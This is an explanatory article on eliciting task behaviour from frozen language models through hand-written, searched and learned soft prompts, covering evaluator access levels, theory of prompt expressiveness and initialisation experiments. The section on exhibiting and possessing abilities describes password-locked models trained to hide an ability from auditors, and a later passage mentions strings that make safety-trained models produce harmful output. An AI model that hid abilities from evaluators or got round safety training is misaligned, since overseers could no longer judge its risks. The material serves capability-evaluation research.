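# Eliciting task behaviour from frozen AI models with prompts

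## Frozen models, prompts and kinds of access

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for each piece of text that might come next. Its output depends on the input and on its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that the developer set during training. Prompting means changing the input to get the model to do a particular task, such as translating a sentence or sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones, without changing any weights. A model used this way is called frozen. The usual alternative is full fine-tuning, in which the developer trains all the weights further on examples of the task, producing a separate copy of the model for that task.

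A person can write the prompt, a program can search for it, or an algorithm can learn it as a block of numbers that doesn't correspond to any words. Researchers use these methods partly to avoid the cost of fine-tuning and partly to find out what a model can already do. Safety testing depends on the second use, because evaluators want to know whether a model has a dangerous ability before the developer releases it. A poor prompt may lead them to conclude that the model lacks an ability it has.

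### From text to vectors

A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with an identifying number. The model then looks up each number in its embedding matrix, a table that holds one vector (an ordered list of numbers) for every token in the vocabulary. The rest of the network receives only these vectors, called embeddings. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, the documentation of an open-source program for running language models, describes this look-up and notes that a model can also process vectors that match no token in its vocabulary, as soft prompts require.

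The network uses the embeddings to compute a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. GPT-type models predict the next token, add it to the text and repeat. Much of the research on learned prompts used older designs such as BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in a blank anywhere in a sentence, and Google's T5, which reconstructs missing stretches of text. In each case the prompter arranges the input so that the most probable continuation or filling is the answer to the task.

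### One task and three prompts

A standard test for sentiment uses SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews with the labels positive and negative. For the review "a real joy", three kinds of prompt look like this:

- Written by a person: "a real joy. this movie was ____."
- Found by search: "a real joy. atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally ____."
- Learned as vectors: (100 learned vectors) "a real joy. It was ____."

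*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) compared a hand-written prompt with one found by automated search, leaving the models' weights unchanged. With the hand-written prompt, which counted "fantastic" as positive and "terrible" as negative, RoBERTa classified 85.2% of the test sentences correctly. With the searched prompt it reached 91.4%, and BERT went from 63.2% to 82.3%. The gain does not come from the searched prompt's odd wording alone. The search also chose the words that stand for each class, such as "marvelous" and "philanthrop" for positive, and it used the labelled training set. Shin and colleagues wrote the manual prompt beforehand as a single informed guess, whereas the search over settings took two days on eight graphics processors.

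Both of these are hard prompts because they consist of ordinary tokens. The third example follows *PPT* (Gu, Han and colleagues, 2021), which puts a soft prompt before the review and keeps a little ordinary text after it. The template is the fixed text and the position of the blank. The verbaliser maps classes to label words, here positive to "great" and negative to "terrible".

### How prompt tuning works

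Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, gave the method its present form: freeze the whole model, put a short sequence of vectors in front of the embedded input, and learn only those vectors. In the notation of Gu and colleagues, training looks for the soft prompt P that does the following:

maximise over P:  Σ log p( blank = v(y) | [P; f(x)] )

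Here x is an input such as a review, y is its correct label, f is the template, v is the verbaliser, and the semicolon means P comes directly before the templated input. The sum runs over the labelled training examples. If the model gives the correct label word a probability of 0.6, that example contributes log 0.6, or about −0.51. A probability of 0.9 would contribute about −0.11.

In each training step, the model embeds the n tokens of f(x) as a matrix with one row per token. The p vectors of the soft prompt go on top, and the resulting matrix of p + n rows passes through the network like any other input. The training program reads off the probability of the correct label word, uses backpropagation to compute how that probability would change with each number in P, and shifts those numbers slightly to raise the probability. Lester and colleagues repeated this for 30,000 steps, with 32 examples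 in each.

Training a soft prompt requires backpropagating through the network, even though the network's weights don't change. In *Scaling Down to Scale Up*, a survey of parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods, Lialin, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) list prompt tuning as saving storage and memory but not reducing backpropagation. Anyone who trains a soft prompt this way needs to run the model or have the cooperation of someone who does.

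The number of trained values is small. Gu and colleagues used 100 vectors with the largest T5 model, whose embeddings have 4,096 numbers each. This gives 409,600 trained values and 11 billion frozen weights, or about one trained value for every 27,000 weights. A prompt of five vectors needs 20,480. One copy of the model can therefore serve many tasks, each with its own small file of trained values.

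The 409,600 adjustable numbers still allow far more prompts than text does. Every hard prompt of 100 tokens corresponds to one setting of those numbers, the embeddings of its tokens, and prompt tuning can also search infinitely many other settings. Training may not find a better prompt among them, though. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (Li, Su and Collier, 2025) reports that training converges with difficulty and depends on the initialisation (the values the prompt starts from) and the learning rate. The frozen network also limits what any prefix can do. Tuned prompts are less portable than text prompts because anyone can type text into a different model, but a vector of 4,096 numbers does not fit a model such as the larger RoBERTa, whose embeddings have 1,024.

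### Frozen models and closed models

A model is frozen if the prompter leaves its weights unchanged, and closed if the developer restricts other people's access to them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a closed-weight model as one that people can reach only through an API (an interface for sending requests to the developer's servers) or similar means. Lester and colleagues kept T5 frozen in their experiments, but its weights are public, so they could compute gradients. A developer can do the same with its own closed model. Customers can also change a closed model's weights without seeing them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of customers who fine-tune GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure service.

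Charnock and colleagues sort evaluators' access into black-box (queries and outputs), grey-box (limited access to the model's internals) and white-box (full access, including gradients). Their grey-box category includes token probabilities, input embeddings and some kinds of fine-tuning. Prompting methods differ in which of these they need, so a finer division is more useful here.

| Level of access | What goes in and comes out | Methods that become possible |
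|---|---|---|
| 1. Text only | Text in, text out | Hand-written prompts; examples shown in the prompt; text search that marks each answer right or wrong |
| 2. Text with token probabilities | Text in, text out with probabilities for some tokens | Text search that scores a prompt by the probability of the label word |
| 3. Input vectors accepted, no gradients | Vectors in, probabilities or logits out | Using a finished soft prompt; fitting a soft prompt by trial and error |
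| 4. Gradients | As level 3, plus how the output would change with each input vector | Ordinary prompt tuning; gradient-guided text search such as *AutoPrompt* |

Token probabilities help because marking answers right or wrong is coarse. On 32 examples a prompt can get only 33 different scores, and many small improvements don't change the score. Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*, found that a search guided by accuracy did significantly worse than one guided by a score computed from the logits. Commercial services provide this information only in part. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide the company has since archived, describes an option that returns the log-probability of each output token and of at most five likely alternatives at each position, so a label word outside that list gets no log-probability. According to *Create chat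 completion*, OpenAI's reference page for the same interface, support for such options varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models.

The third level matters because Sun and colleagues showed that a soft prompt can be fitted without gradients. Their prompt had 50 vectors of 1,024 numbers, or 51,200 values, too many for trial and error. They therefore searched over 500 numbers and used a fixed random matrix to expand each candidate into a full-sized change to the starting prompt. An evolutionary algorithm generated 20 candidates at a time, used the model's logits for the training examples to score them, and moved towards the better ones, within a budget of 8,000 calls to the model. On seven classification tasks, with 16 labelled examples per class, the average score was 73.0, against 63.5 for gradient-based prompt tuning and 78.9 for full fine-tuning. They also claim to beat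 full fine-tuning, based on a second version that averaged 83.9, in which the prompts for three of the tasks started from a prompt already trained on a large labelled dataset of a similar kind.

This method requires a service that accepts vectors as input, which an ordinary text interface does not. vLLM has an option for this that the operator must switch on, but its documentation advises enabling it only for trusted users because input of the wrong shape may crash the program. Some forms of grey-box access are also insufficient. For example, Charnock and colleagues list the ability to observe input embeddings, which does not by itself allow users to supply their own.

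A developer can let outsiders compute gradients without handing over the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes "de facto white-box" access, under which an auditor can run any computation on a model, including gradients, but cannot copy its parameters. Outside evaluators rarely seem to get anything close to this. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most current third-party evaluations typically have black-box access, and Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators tend to get access for days rather than weeks. They place gradient access in the highest of their three tiers, above the one they match to "the state of the art" in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. An outsider therefore cannot currently train an ordinary soft prompt on a closed model unless the developer makes a special arrangement.

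Finding a prompt can require a different kind of access than using it. The *AutoPrompt* search requires gradients, but the prompt it produces is plain text. An evaluator could run the search on an open model and try the prompt on a closed one, though it might not work there.

### Two meanings of "few-shot"

In few-shot prompting, the prompter writes a few solved examples into the prompt and then adds the new case. Nothing is trained, and text-only access is enough. In few-shot tuning, a training program uses a small number of labelled examples to adjust a prompt, and the examples need not appear in the input afterwards. Tuning a soft prompt this way requires the third or fourth level of access.

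The label for a training set also doesn't fully show how many examples a study used. Gu and colleagues trained on 32 examples but used another 32 to choose settings such as the learning rate. Sun and colleagues used 16 examples per class, which comes to 32 for a two-class task and 224 for their largest task, which has 14 classes.

Comparisons between the two kinds of method can mislead readers who overlook how much data each one used. Lester and colleagues report that a soft prompt on a mid-sized T5 model beat few-shot prompting of GPT-3, which is more than 220 times larger, on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. They trained their soft prompts on the full training sets, while GPT-3 had only the few examples that fitted in its input. Sun and colleagues compared the methods under more similar conditions, using one model and small samples. A prompt with up to 32 examples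 averaged 59.4, a hand-written prompt with no examples averaged 62.6, and their tuned prompt averaged 73.0. The model was RoBERTa, which has 355 million weights and was trained to fill in blanks, so the result is weak evidence about the much larger models for which few-shot prompting became popular.

### Exhibiting and possessing an ability

Whether a prompt has elicited an ability or supplied it depends on what it means for a model to have one. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) give an account they call informal in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A model exhibits an ability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the ability if it does so under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself effectively provide the ability. In their example, translating single words from French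 into English, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator but could not contain a French–English dictionary.

An ability is hidden from a party if a reasonable prompt would bring it out but the party does not know that prompt. The same ability can therefore be hidden from an auditor and known to the developer. Greenblatt and colleagues create this situation on purpose by training models to perform well only when the prompt contains a password.

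One reasonable prompt that works is enough to show that a model has an ability. Showing that it lacks the ability requires ruling out every reasonable prompt, including those nobody has thought of, which no finite set of tests can do. The definition also excludes abilities that a little fine-tuning would bring out, as Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge. Those abilities matter wherever users can obtain the weights or pay for fine-tuning.

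It is hard to judge whether a soft prompt meets the "reasonable" condition. Shin and colleagues argued that text prompts give a lower bound on what a model knows. They contrasted them with probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, which can succeed because of what their own extra parameters learned rather than what the model knows. A soft prompt also adds learned parameters. Testing it on fresh examples rules out memorised answers, but the vectors may still have picked up a rule from the training data. A reader can check a text prompt for a dictionary, but nobody can do that with 409,600 numbers, so the judgement has to rest on indirect evidence, such as how few labelled examples were enough, or whether the same training also succeeds on a model known to lack the ability.

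## Theory: what a prompt can and cannot change in a fixed model

How a network processes a prompt partly determines whether the prompt can give the model a new ability or only bring out what it has already learned. Most current language models are transformers, which alternate between two operations. Attention mixes information from different positions in the input, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. A prompt can therefore affect the rest of the input only through attention. A few lines of algebra give the prompt's exact effect in a single layer. Researchers have proved some general results for whole networks, but mostly for idealised or specially built models.

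### One prompt vector in one attention head

Each attention layer contains one or more heads, which work in parallel. To update a given position, a head computes a score for every position it can draw on and converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It then returns the weighted average of a set of vectors called values, one for each position. If the content tokens have scores s_1 to s_n and values v_1 to v_n, the weights and the output are:

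a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_r)

output = Σ a_j v_j

Now add one prompt vector with score s_0 and value v_prompt. The content tokens keep their scores, because each score depends only on that token and the position the head is updating. The sum under the fraction gains one term, exp(s_0), which gives:

α = exp(s_0) / (exp(s_0) + Σ exp(s_r))

new weight of token j = (1 − α) a_j

new output = α·v_prompt + (1 − α)·Σ a_j v_j

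Every content weight shrinks by the same factor, so the ratio between any two stays the same. For example, suppose two content tokens have exponentiated scores of 3 and 1, and values of (4, 0) and (0, 4). Their weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is (3, 1). A prompt vector with an exponentiated score of 4 and a value of (0, 6) takes 4/8 of the weight, so α is 0.5. The content weights fall to 0.375 and 0.125, still a ratio of three to one. The new output is half of (0, 6) plus half of (3, 1), or (1.5, 3.5).

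The second number is now larger, so the prompt could change the model's answer. But no prompt vector can make this head give the second token more weight than the first. Full fine-tuning can, because it changes the matrices that produce the scores.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) conclude in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that a prompt cannot change the relative attention over the content and can only bias the layer's output in a fixed direction. The input affects the strength of this bias, through α, but not its direction. Their analysis centres on prefix-tuning, a more powerful relative of prompt tuning that learns vectors for every layer instead of only for the input. Soft and hard prompts are special cases of prefix-tuning, so the same limit applies to them. Petrov and colleagues also found the predicted pattern in the first layer of LLaMA, an openly available language model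 from Meta.

A longer prompt can push the output in more directions, up to one for each vector, but trained prefixes seem to make little use of this. Petrov and colleagues found that attention was split among the prefix vectors in nearly the same proportions whatever the input. They suggest that each vector has to both attract attention and set the direction of the bias, and that these two functions compete during training.

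### Why later layers loosen the limit

The derivation assumes that the prompt does not change the content vectors entering the layer. For a soft or hard prompt, this holds only in the first layer. Once the prompt has moved an output from (3, 1) to (1.5, 3.5), the second layer computes its scores from different vectors and may give most weight to a different token.

Petrov and colleagues work this out for two attention layers with nothing between them. Apart from scaling factors, the score between two tokens in the second layer becomes the sum of the original score, a term that depends only on the first token, a term that depends only on the second, and a constant. A prompt can therefore raise the scores of all tokens of a certain kind, but it cannot change the rule by which two tokens interact, because that rule appears only in the original score. Fine-tuning can change that rule as well.

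Real transformers also have MLPs between the attention layers, and these can turn a simple shift into a complicated change. Petrov and colleagues argue that prompting probably remains much less flexible than fine-tuning even in deep networks, but they leave the formal analysis open. The first version of their paper called prompting "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning and claimed that prompts "cannot" learn tasks requiring new attention patterns. The revised abstract of April 2024 fits the evidence better, replacing these phrases with "potentially less expressive" and "may not be able to".

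### Old and new skills in small transformers

To see the limit in practice, Petrov and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks that required known skills. One model, with a single layer and a single attention head, learned to sort ten digits into ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort them into descending order with 85% accuracy, but tuning a one-vector prefix instead gave 0%. The model had learned to give most weight to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not reverse this.

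A second model had four heads and was trained on four tasks in equal shares: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so the model got each one right about a quarter of the time. A prefix tuned for one task raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98%. The heads probably work on all four solutions in parallel, with the bias from the prefix selecting one of them. This is a clear case of elicitation, since the model already had the mechanisms for all four tasks.

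Prefixes could also combine skills. With a prefix of ten vectors, a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks reached 93% on a task it had never seen, sorting in ascending order and then adding one. But with a prefix for counting how often each digit occurs in the sequence, it reached only 1%.

The small number of trained values does not explain the failure at counting. In a four-layer model with the same training, Petrov and colleagues compared a prefix of 12 vectors with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small, restricted change to the weights. With the same number of trained values, LoRA reached 92% on the counting task and the prefix reached 0%.

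### The prompt as evidence about the task

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, a paper from Google DeepMind, start from what pre-training does instead of from the attention formula. During pre-training, a model has to predict sequences that come from many different sources, or tasks, without a label saying which one is active. The best way to do this is Bayesian prediction. The predictor keeps a probability for each task, updates these probabilities as it sees more of the sequence, and averages the tasks' predictions accordingly:

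P(next token | text so far) = Σ over tasks τ:  P(next token | τ, text so far) · P(τ | text so far)

A sufficiently flexible network trained for long enough to reduce prediction error comes close to this ideal. A prompt then acts as more evidence in the "text so far". It changes the probabilities of the tasks but does not add a task that pre-training left out.

For example, if every bias of a coin from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, the Bayesian predictor gives heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k heads in n tosses. Without a prompt, this probability is 0.5. After a prompt of six tosses with one head, it is 2/8, or 0.25. After 100 tosses with 20 heads, it is 21/102, or about 0.206. Someone can therefore prepare the predictor for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time by prompting it with a long record of tosses from such a coin.

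Genewein and colleagues call prompting optimal if the prompted model predicts the target about as well as the best possible predictor for it. They show that optimal prompting with ordinary tokens is always possible for an ideal Bayesian predictor if the target is a single task and pre-training gave that task a probability above zero, though the prompt may have to be long. They also describe two cases in which optimal prompting may be impossible.

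The first case is a mixture of tasks. Suppose someone picks either a coin with 20% heads or one with 80% heads, with equal chances. A prompt would have to make both biases likely and everything between them unlikely. If the predictor started with all biases equally likely, no record of tosses can do this, because every record produces a distribution with a single peak. Three heads and three tails, for example, make a fair coin the most likely. The same holds for other smooth, single-peaked starting distributions, provided that both the starting distribution and the likelihood are log-concave. But if pre-training had included only those two coins, for example, a record with equal numbers of heads and tails would leave both equally likely.

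The second case is a substantially new task, meaning one that requires behaviour unlike that of any pre-training task. An unseen coin bias doesn't count if pre-training covered the whole range of biases. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to say what counts as new for a frontier model, because nobody has an explicit description of its training tasks and it can already carry out sophisticated procedures.

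### Testing the Bayesian account on coin tosses

Genewein and colleagues then tested the two coin problems on two real networks, an LSTM (an older design that reads a sequence step by step, carrying a memory forward) and a transformer with one attention layer. They pre-trained both on sequences of 100 tosses from coins with random biases. They tuned either prefixes of length six or the weights on sequences of 50 tosses from the target, and tested the results on 2,048 new sequences of 200 tosses.

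| Method | Single coin, 20% heads | Either a 20% or an 80% coin |
|---|---|---|
| Best hard prompt of six tosses | Not optimal | Not optimal |
| Soft prompt of six vectors | Optimal in both networks | Better than no tuning, but not optimal |
| Training all the weights | Very good | Optimal |
| LoRA (transformer only) | Very good | Optimal |

The researchers tried all 64 possible sequences of six tosses as hard prompts for the single coin, and none worked. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees only that some sufficiently long prompt will work. The soft prompt succeeded at the same length because its vectors can put the network into states that no sequence of six tosses produces. The Bayesian theory does not cover such vectors, only ordinary tokens. On the two-coin target, however, soft prompts still hit the theory's limit for hard prompts, even with 25 vectors.

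Soft prompts also had a strong effect on a transformer with random weights and no pre-training, but little effect on the untrained LSTM. With a tuned soft prompt, the transformer predicted tosses of coins with random bias almost as well as possible, but only up to the 50 tosses used in tuning, after which its performance fell quickly. The soft prompt cannot have elicited something learned in pre-training, so its success came from the tuning data and from computations that happen to be available in a random network. Tuning can therefore supply an ability as well as elicit one, although these experiments used 256,000 sequences for a very simple task, far more than the 32 examples common in few-shot tuning.

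### Universality and the two-example counterexample

The limits so far concern models that are already trained. A prompt can do far more if the designer chooses the weights with prompting in mind. In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) prove that, for any chosen accuracy, there is a single transformer and prompt length that can approximate every function in a broad family, using a different soft prompt for each function. These functions map sequences of a fixed length to sequences of the same length, with all values between 0 and 1. They must also be Lipschitz with a common constant, which limits how much the output can change when the input changes slightly.

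The proof builds the transformer by hand. It divides the inputs and outputs into a fine grid, which leaves a finite number of functions, and numbers each one. With four possible inputs and four possible outputs, for instance, there are 4⁴ = 256 functions. The designer puts instructions for carrying out every function into the weights in advance, and the prompt selects one by encoding its number.

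For an ordinary single-layer transformer, Wang and colleagues prove nearly the opposite. They construct a dataset of only two examples that no soft prompt of any length can make the layer reproduce exactly. The two inputs end in the same token, x_0, but require different outputs at that position. The theorem assumes that:

- the matrices that produce the attention scores and values have full rank, so none of them is degenerate;
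- the MLP is able to produce the required outputs, and the two inputs give different results after attention;
- the vectors have enough dimensions for the construction, which means at least four if the MLP is invertible (each output comes from exactly one input).

In the attention formula, the prompt contributes the same vector, u, to both examples because the position being updated holds the same token in each. Only the weight on u can differ. Suppose, in a simplified two-dimensional version, that the content shifts the output upwards in both examples, by different amounts. If the first example requires a result directly to the right and the second a result directly to the left, u must point down and to the right for the first but down and to the left for the second. No single vector can point in both directions, and adding more prompt vectors doesn't help because they combine into another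 single u shared by both examples.

Wang and colleagues confirmed this on three such datasets with ten-dimensional vectors. Lengthening the prompt beyond a certain point did not reduce the error, but training the MLP or applying LoRA to it brought the error almost to zero.

They also prove that a single-layer model sometimes needs at least n prompt vectors to memorise n examples, where n is smaller than the number of dimensions. LoRA can do it with a number of trained values that grows at the same rate. This does not establish that LoRA needs fewer trained values, because the proofs give a minimum for prompts but only a sufficient number for LoRA.

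Wang and colleagues' result for deeper networks depends on stronger conditions. If every attention block and every MLP shrinks the differences between inputs, the whole network is invertible, so two different inputs can never give exactly the same output, and no prompt can fit a dataset that requires them to. The condition on attention holds only while the prompt vectors stay below a certain size. When Wang and colleagues tuned soft prompts on the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, the size of the prompt vectors kept growing until the training error levelled off. They interpret this growth as a way around the limit, but it does not show that LLaMA ever met the theorem's conditions.

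### Hard prompts against soft prompts

Petrov and colleagues show that some networks can exploit the additional freedom that soft prompts have over hard ones. With a vocabulary of V tokens, a single hard token can select at most V different continuations. They construct a transformer in which a single learned vector can select any of the V^N possible N-token continuations. One learned vector can also specify any rule that maps a one-token question to a one-token answer. With a vocabulary of three tokens, there are 27 such rules, and a single hard token can select only three of them.

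These transformers contain a look-up procedure that real models are unlikely to learn, but some evidence also comes from a real model, LLaMA-7B. Its 32,000 possible single-token prompts led to 24,426 different continuations. By varying one input vector instead, Petrov and colleagues found 46,812 different ten-token continuations, without searching exhaustively. These counts don't show how many of the continuations are useful.

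*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) proves, among other results, that finding a good hard prompt can be computationally difficult. Given a transformer, some question–answer pairs and a limit on the prompt's length, deciding whether any hard prompt reaches a target error is NP-complete, even with a single pair. No known algorithm solves every problem in this class quickly. The proof translates a standard logic problem into a transformer and a task, so that finding a suitable prompt would solve the logic problem. This is a worst-case result, and search on an ordinary model may be much easier.

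The same paper shows that for some sets of questions, no transformer can use hard prompts of reasonable length to produce every possible set of answers with low error. "Reasonable" here means that the prompt's length grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the answers. Prompt length causes problems in both directions:

- **Short prompts.** There are far fewer ten-token prompts than 20-token answers, so ten-token prompts cannot select every such answer. As an answer gets longer, the effect of a short prompt on its later parts also fades, and the average error per token stays almost the same as without the prompt.
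- **Long prompts.** When the prompt is much longer than the question and the answer, the model gives nearly the same answer to all questions that have the same length and last token. The attention formula gives an intuition for this: as the prompt takes more of the weight, 1 − α shrinks and the question contributes less.

Prompts can avoid both problems if their length stays proportional to the answer's length, but Yu and colleagues prove this only for certain transformers. The theorems also don't give thresholds for any particular model, so they don't show whether a 1,000-token instruction, for example, is too long.

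A further theorem concerns whether a prompt that works on N examples will work on new ones. For all prompts of up to L tokens from a vocabulary of T, with probability 1 − δ:

gap ≤ ( √(8L·ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5·ln(1/δ)) ) / √N

The gap is the difference between how often the prompt reaches a set error level on the N examples and how often it does so across all cases. For a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 32,000, guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 90,000 examples. With 32 examples, the formula gives a limit of 5.3, which is uninformative because the gap can never exceed 1. The bound covers every prompt of that length, including the worst, so a particular prompt may generalise far better. But a good score on a small sample is weak evidence that a prompt generalises when a search has tried many prompts on that same sample.

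Yu and colleagues explain that their negative results do not contradict the earlier universality theorems, which concern soft prompts or transformers built for the purpose. In the universality theorem of Wang and colleagues, the designer first fixes the family of functions and then builds a network for it, whereas someone prompting an existing model must use the network that pre-training produced. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) argue, as their title indicates, that *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator*. Showing that prompting can change a pre-trained model's behaviour arbitrarily is different from showing that it can do so for every model.

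### A prompt that exists and a prompt that training finds

Proving that a suitable prompt exists for a given model does not show how to find it. Gradient descent may stop at a mediocre prompt, and a text search covers only a tiny part of the possible prompts. For example, Sun and colleagues' gradient-free search evidently found better prompts than gradient-based tuning did on the same tasks.

In prefix-tuning, researchers often compute the prefix vectors from other trained quantities instead of training them directly, a technique called reparameterisation. After training, they keep only the prefix vectors. *Revisiting Prefix-tuning* (2024) reports that the structure this creates is crucial for competitive results in both language and vision tasks. Direct training could in principle arrive at the same vectors, so reparameterisation makes good prefixes easier to find without expanding the set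 of possible prefixes.

Petrov and colleagues suggest that if prefix-tuning fails on a task, the model probably lacks one of the skills the task requires. This inference is sound for their small transformers, because they knew which skills each model had learned and could explain the failure from the model's attention pattern. In a model whose skills are unknown, failure could instead mean that training did not find a prefix that would have worked.

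### From small models to large ones

The one-layer sorting model failed because it had one head and one learned pattern of attention. A large language model has many heads in many layers, and its training data contain sorted lists of every kind, so it has almost certainly already learned descending order, which was new to the small model. Petrov and colleagues say that they mostly studied toy problems, and they leave to future work how far the limits apply to large pre-trained transformers. Wang and colleagues likewise list extending their two-example theorem to several layers as an open step.

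Depth alone does not remove the limits. The 40-layer model still failed at counting, probably because it had not learned the necessary operations from its four training tasks. A large model differs from such a model mainly in the range of skills that a prompt can select and combine. Genewein and colleagues expect the Bayesian account to become more accurate as models improve, but they note that limited data, imperfect training and unusual inputs can make real models depart from it.

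Petrov and colleagues nevertheless conclude that safety training masks undesirable skills in deployed models without removing them. Other researchers have found strings of text that make safety-trained models produce harmful output. Petrov and colleagues argue that if prompts cannot create new behaviour, these models must still have the skills to produce that output. This is plausible for text prompts, since a short string carries little information about how to do a complex task. The argument is weaker for soft prompts, because a tuned prompt worked well on an untrained transformer.

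## Few-shot experiments on how a learned prompt is initialised

Even when a good soft prompt exists, training may not find it from some starting values. With thousands of labelled examples, training can find a good prompt for a large model from almost any start, but with a few dozen it often doesn't. In 2021, Gu and colleagues tuned soft prompts for an 11-billion-weight T5 model on 32 film reviews. Prompts that started from random values averaged 70.5% accuracy on new reviews, while prompts that started from pre-trained values averaged 93.5%.

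### Model size and starting values with full training sets

Lester and colleagues had tested the effect of initialisation earlier that year, but with much more data. They tuned soft prompts for five sizes of T5, using the full training set of each SuperGLUE task. With the smaller models, prompt tuning scored well below full fine-tuning. The gap narrowed as the models grew and disappeared at the largest size, T5-XXL, where prompt tuning also matched a stronger form of fine-tuning that trains one model on all eight tasks.

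They compared three ways of initialising the 100 vectors:

- random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5;
- the embeddings of tokens drawn from the 5,000 most common in T5's vocabulary;
- the embeddings of the task's label words, with common tokens filling the remaining positions.

Initialising the prompt with label words worked best, and random numbers worked worst. The differences were large for the smaller models but disappeared at T5-XXL. *Residual Prompt Tuning* (Razdaibiedina, Mao and colleagues, 2023) reports that common tokens beat random numbers by up to 10 points in average SuperGLUE score.

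Lester and colleagues reasoned that a soft prompt does the same job as text placed before the input, so vectors that resemble words are a sensible place to start. The trained prompts fit this idea, and vectors that started as label words usually stayed closest to those words in the vocabulary. Prompts that started elsewhere also ended up with vectors close to the label words, but spread over several positions. Training therefore seems to store the possible answers in the prompt, and a prompt that starts from the label words already contains some of that information.

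The model's pre-training also mattered. In T5's gap-filling task, every answer begins with a special marker. A frozen model still starts its output this way, so Lester and colleagues first trained T5 for another 100,000 steps on continuing ordinary text. Without this step, the three middle-sized models never produced a valid label on many tasks and scored 0% on them. The results varied little over three runs, so repeating the experiment would not have shown that the set-up was at fault. T5-XXL did well even without the extra training.

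With T5-XXL and full training sets, separate training runs gave almost the same results. Lester and colleagues trained five prompts for each SuperGLUE task. The average score was 90.5, and picking the best prompt for each task raised it to 91.0. Both scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same development data to decide when to stop training and to report results.

### Five starts with 32 examples

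Gu and colleagues ran a pilot experiment on T5-XXL with 32 examples for training and 32 for choosing settings. They again used 100 vectors, and they tested each initialisation with five random seeds. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation in brackets. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

| Starting values | SST-2 | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 70.5 (15.5) | 61.0 (5.3) |
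| Label words | 58.9 (2.7) | 63.0 (0.4) |
| Random words from the whole vocabulary | 57.0 (4.0) | 58.4 (4.9) |
| Random words from the 1,000 most frequent | 57.9 (4.2) | 57.7 (3.9) |
| Random words from the task's own texts | 58.5 (3.8) | 58.2 (4.0) |
| Full fine-tuning, for comparison | 91.4 (0.8) | 80.8 (2.4) |

Guessing gives about 50% on SST-2. Random starts averaged 70.5 with a standard deviation of 15.5, so some led to prompts little better than guessing and others led to good ones. The word starts varied less on SST-2, but their results were poor. With only five runs, the random-start average is uncertain by about 7 points (15.5/√5), so the pilot is weak evidence that random numbers are a better start than words. It is strong evidence that none of the five starts solves the problem, since the best was still about 21 points behind full fine-tuning on SST-2.

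### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Gu and colleagues concluded that findings about small models do not carry over directly to large ones. But Lester and colleagues had tested a model the same size as the one in Gu's pilot and found that initialisation made no difference. The pilot used only that size, so it cannot show that size was responsible for its results, and the two studies differed in several other ways.

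The most obvious difference between the studies is the amount of training. Lester and colleagues used full datasets, the smallest with about 250 examples, and trained for 30,000 steps. Gu and colleagues made 50 passes through 32 examples in batches of 16, or about 100 steps. Their pilot also used T5 without the extra training on ordinary text. When they added 10,000 steps of that training, instead of 100,000, randomly initialised prompts reached 77.6% on SST-2, still far below full fine-tuning.

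The small training set probably explains most of the disagreement. When Gu and colleagues trained on all of SST-2, randomly initialised prompts reached 96.8%, slightly above the 96.1% for full fine-tuning, so T5-XXL has no general difficulty with random starts. The small number of steps may also have contributed, because soft prompts need many more steps than full fine-tuning to converge. The pilot reduced the examples and the steps together, so it doesn't show how much each mattered.

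### How pre-trained prompt tuning works

Gu and colleagues' solution, pre-trained prompt tuning or PPT, first trains the soft prompt on a general task for which examples are plentiful. The general task has the same format as the target task, and a program can build most of its examples from unlabelled text. There are three formats:

- **Sentence pairs.** The model sees two sentences and has to output "yes" if the second directly follows the first in a document, "maybe" if both come from the same document but are not neighbours, and "no" if they come from different documents. This resembles target tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows logically from another.
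- **Multiple choice.** The model sees a sentence and six candidates labelled A to F, and has to output the letter of the one that comes next to it in the original document. One wrong candidate comes from the same document and four come from others.
- **Single sentences.** For sentiment tasks, a smaller model, RoBERTa, labels sentences from the web on a five-step scale from "terrible" to "great", and a filter removes those with low confidence. The soft prompt then learns to reproduce these labels.

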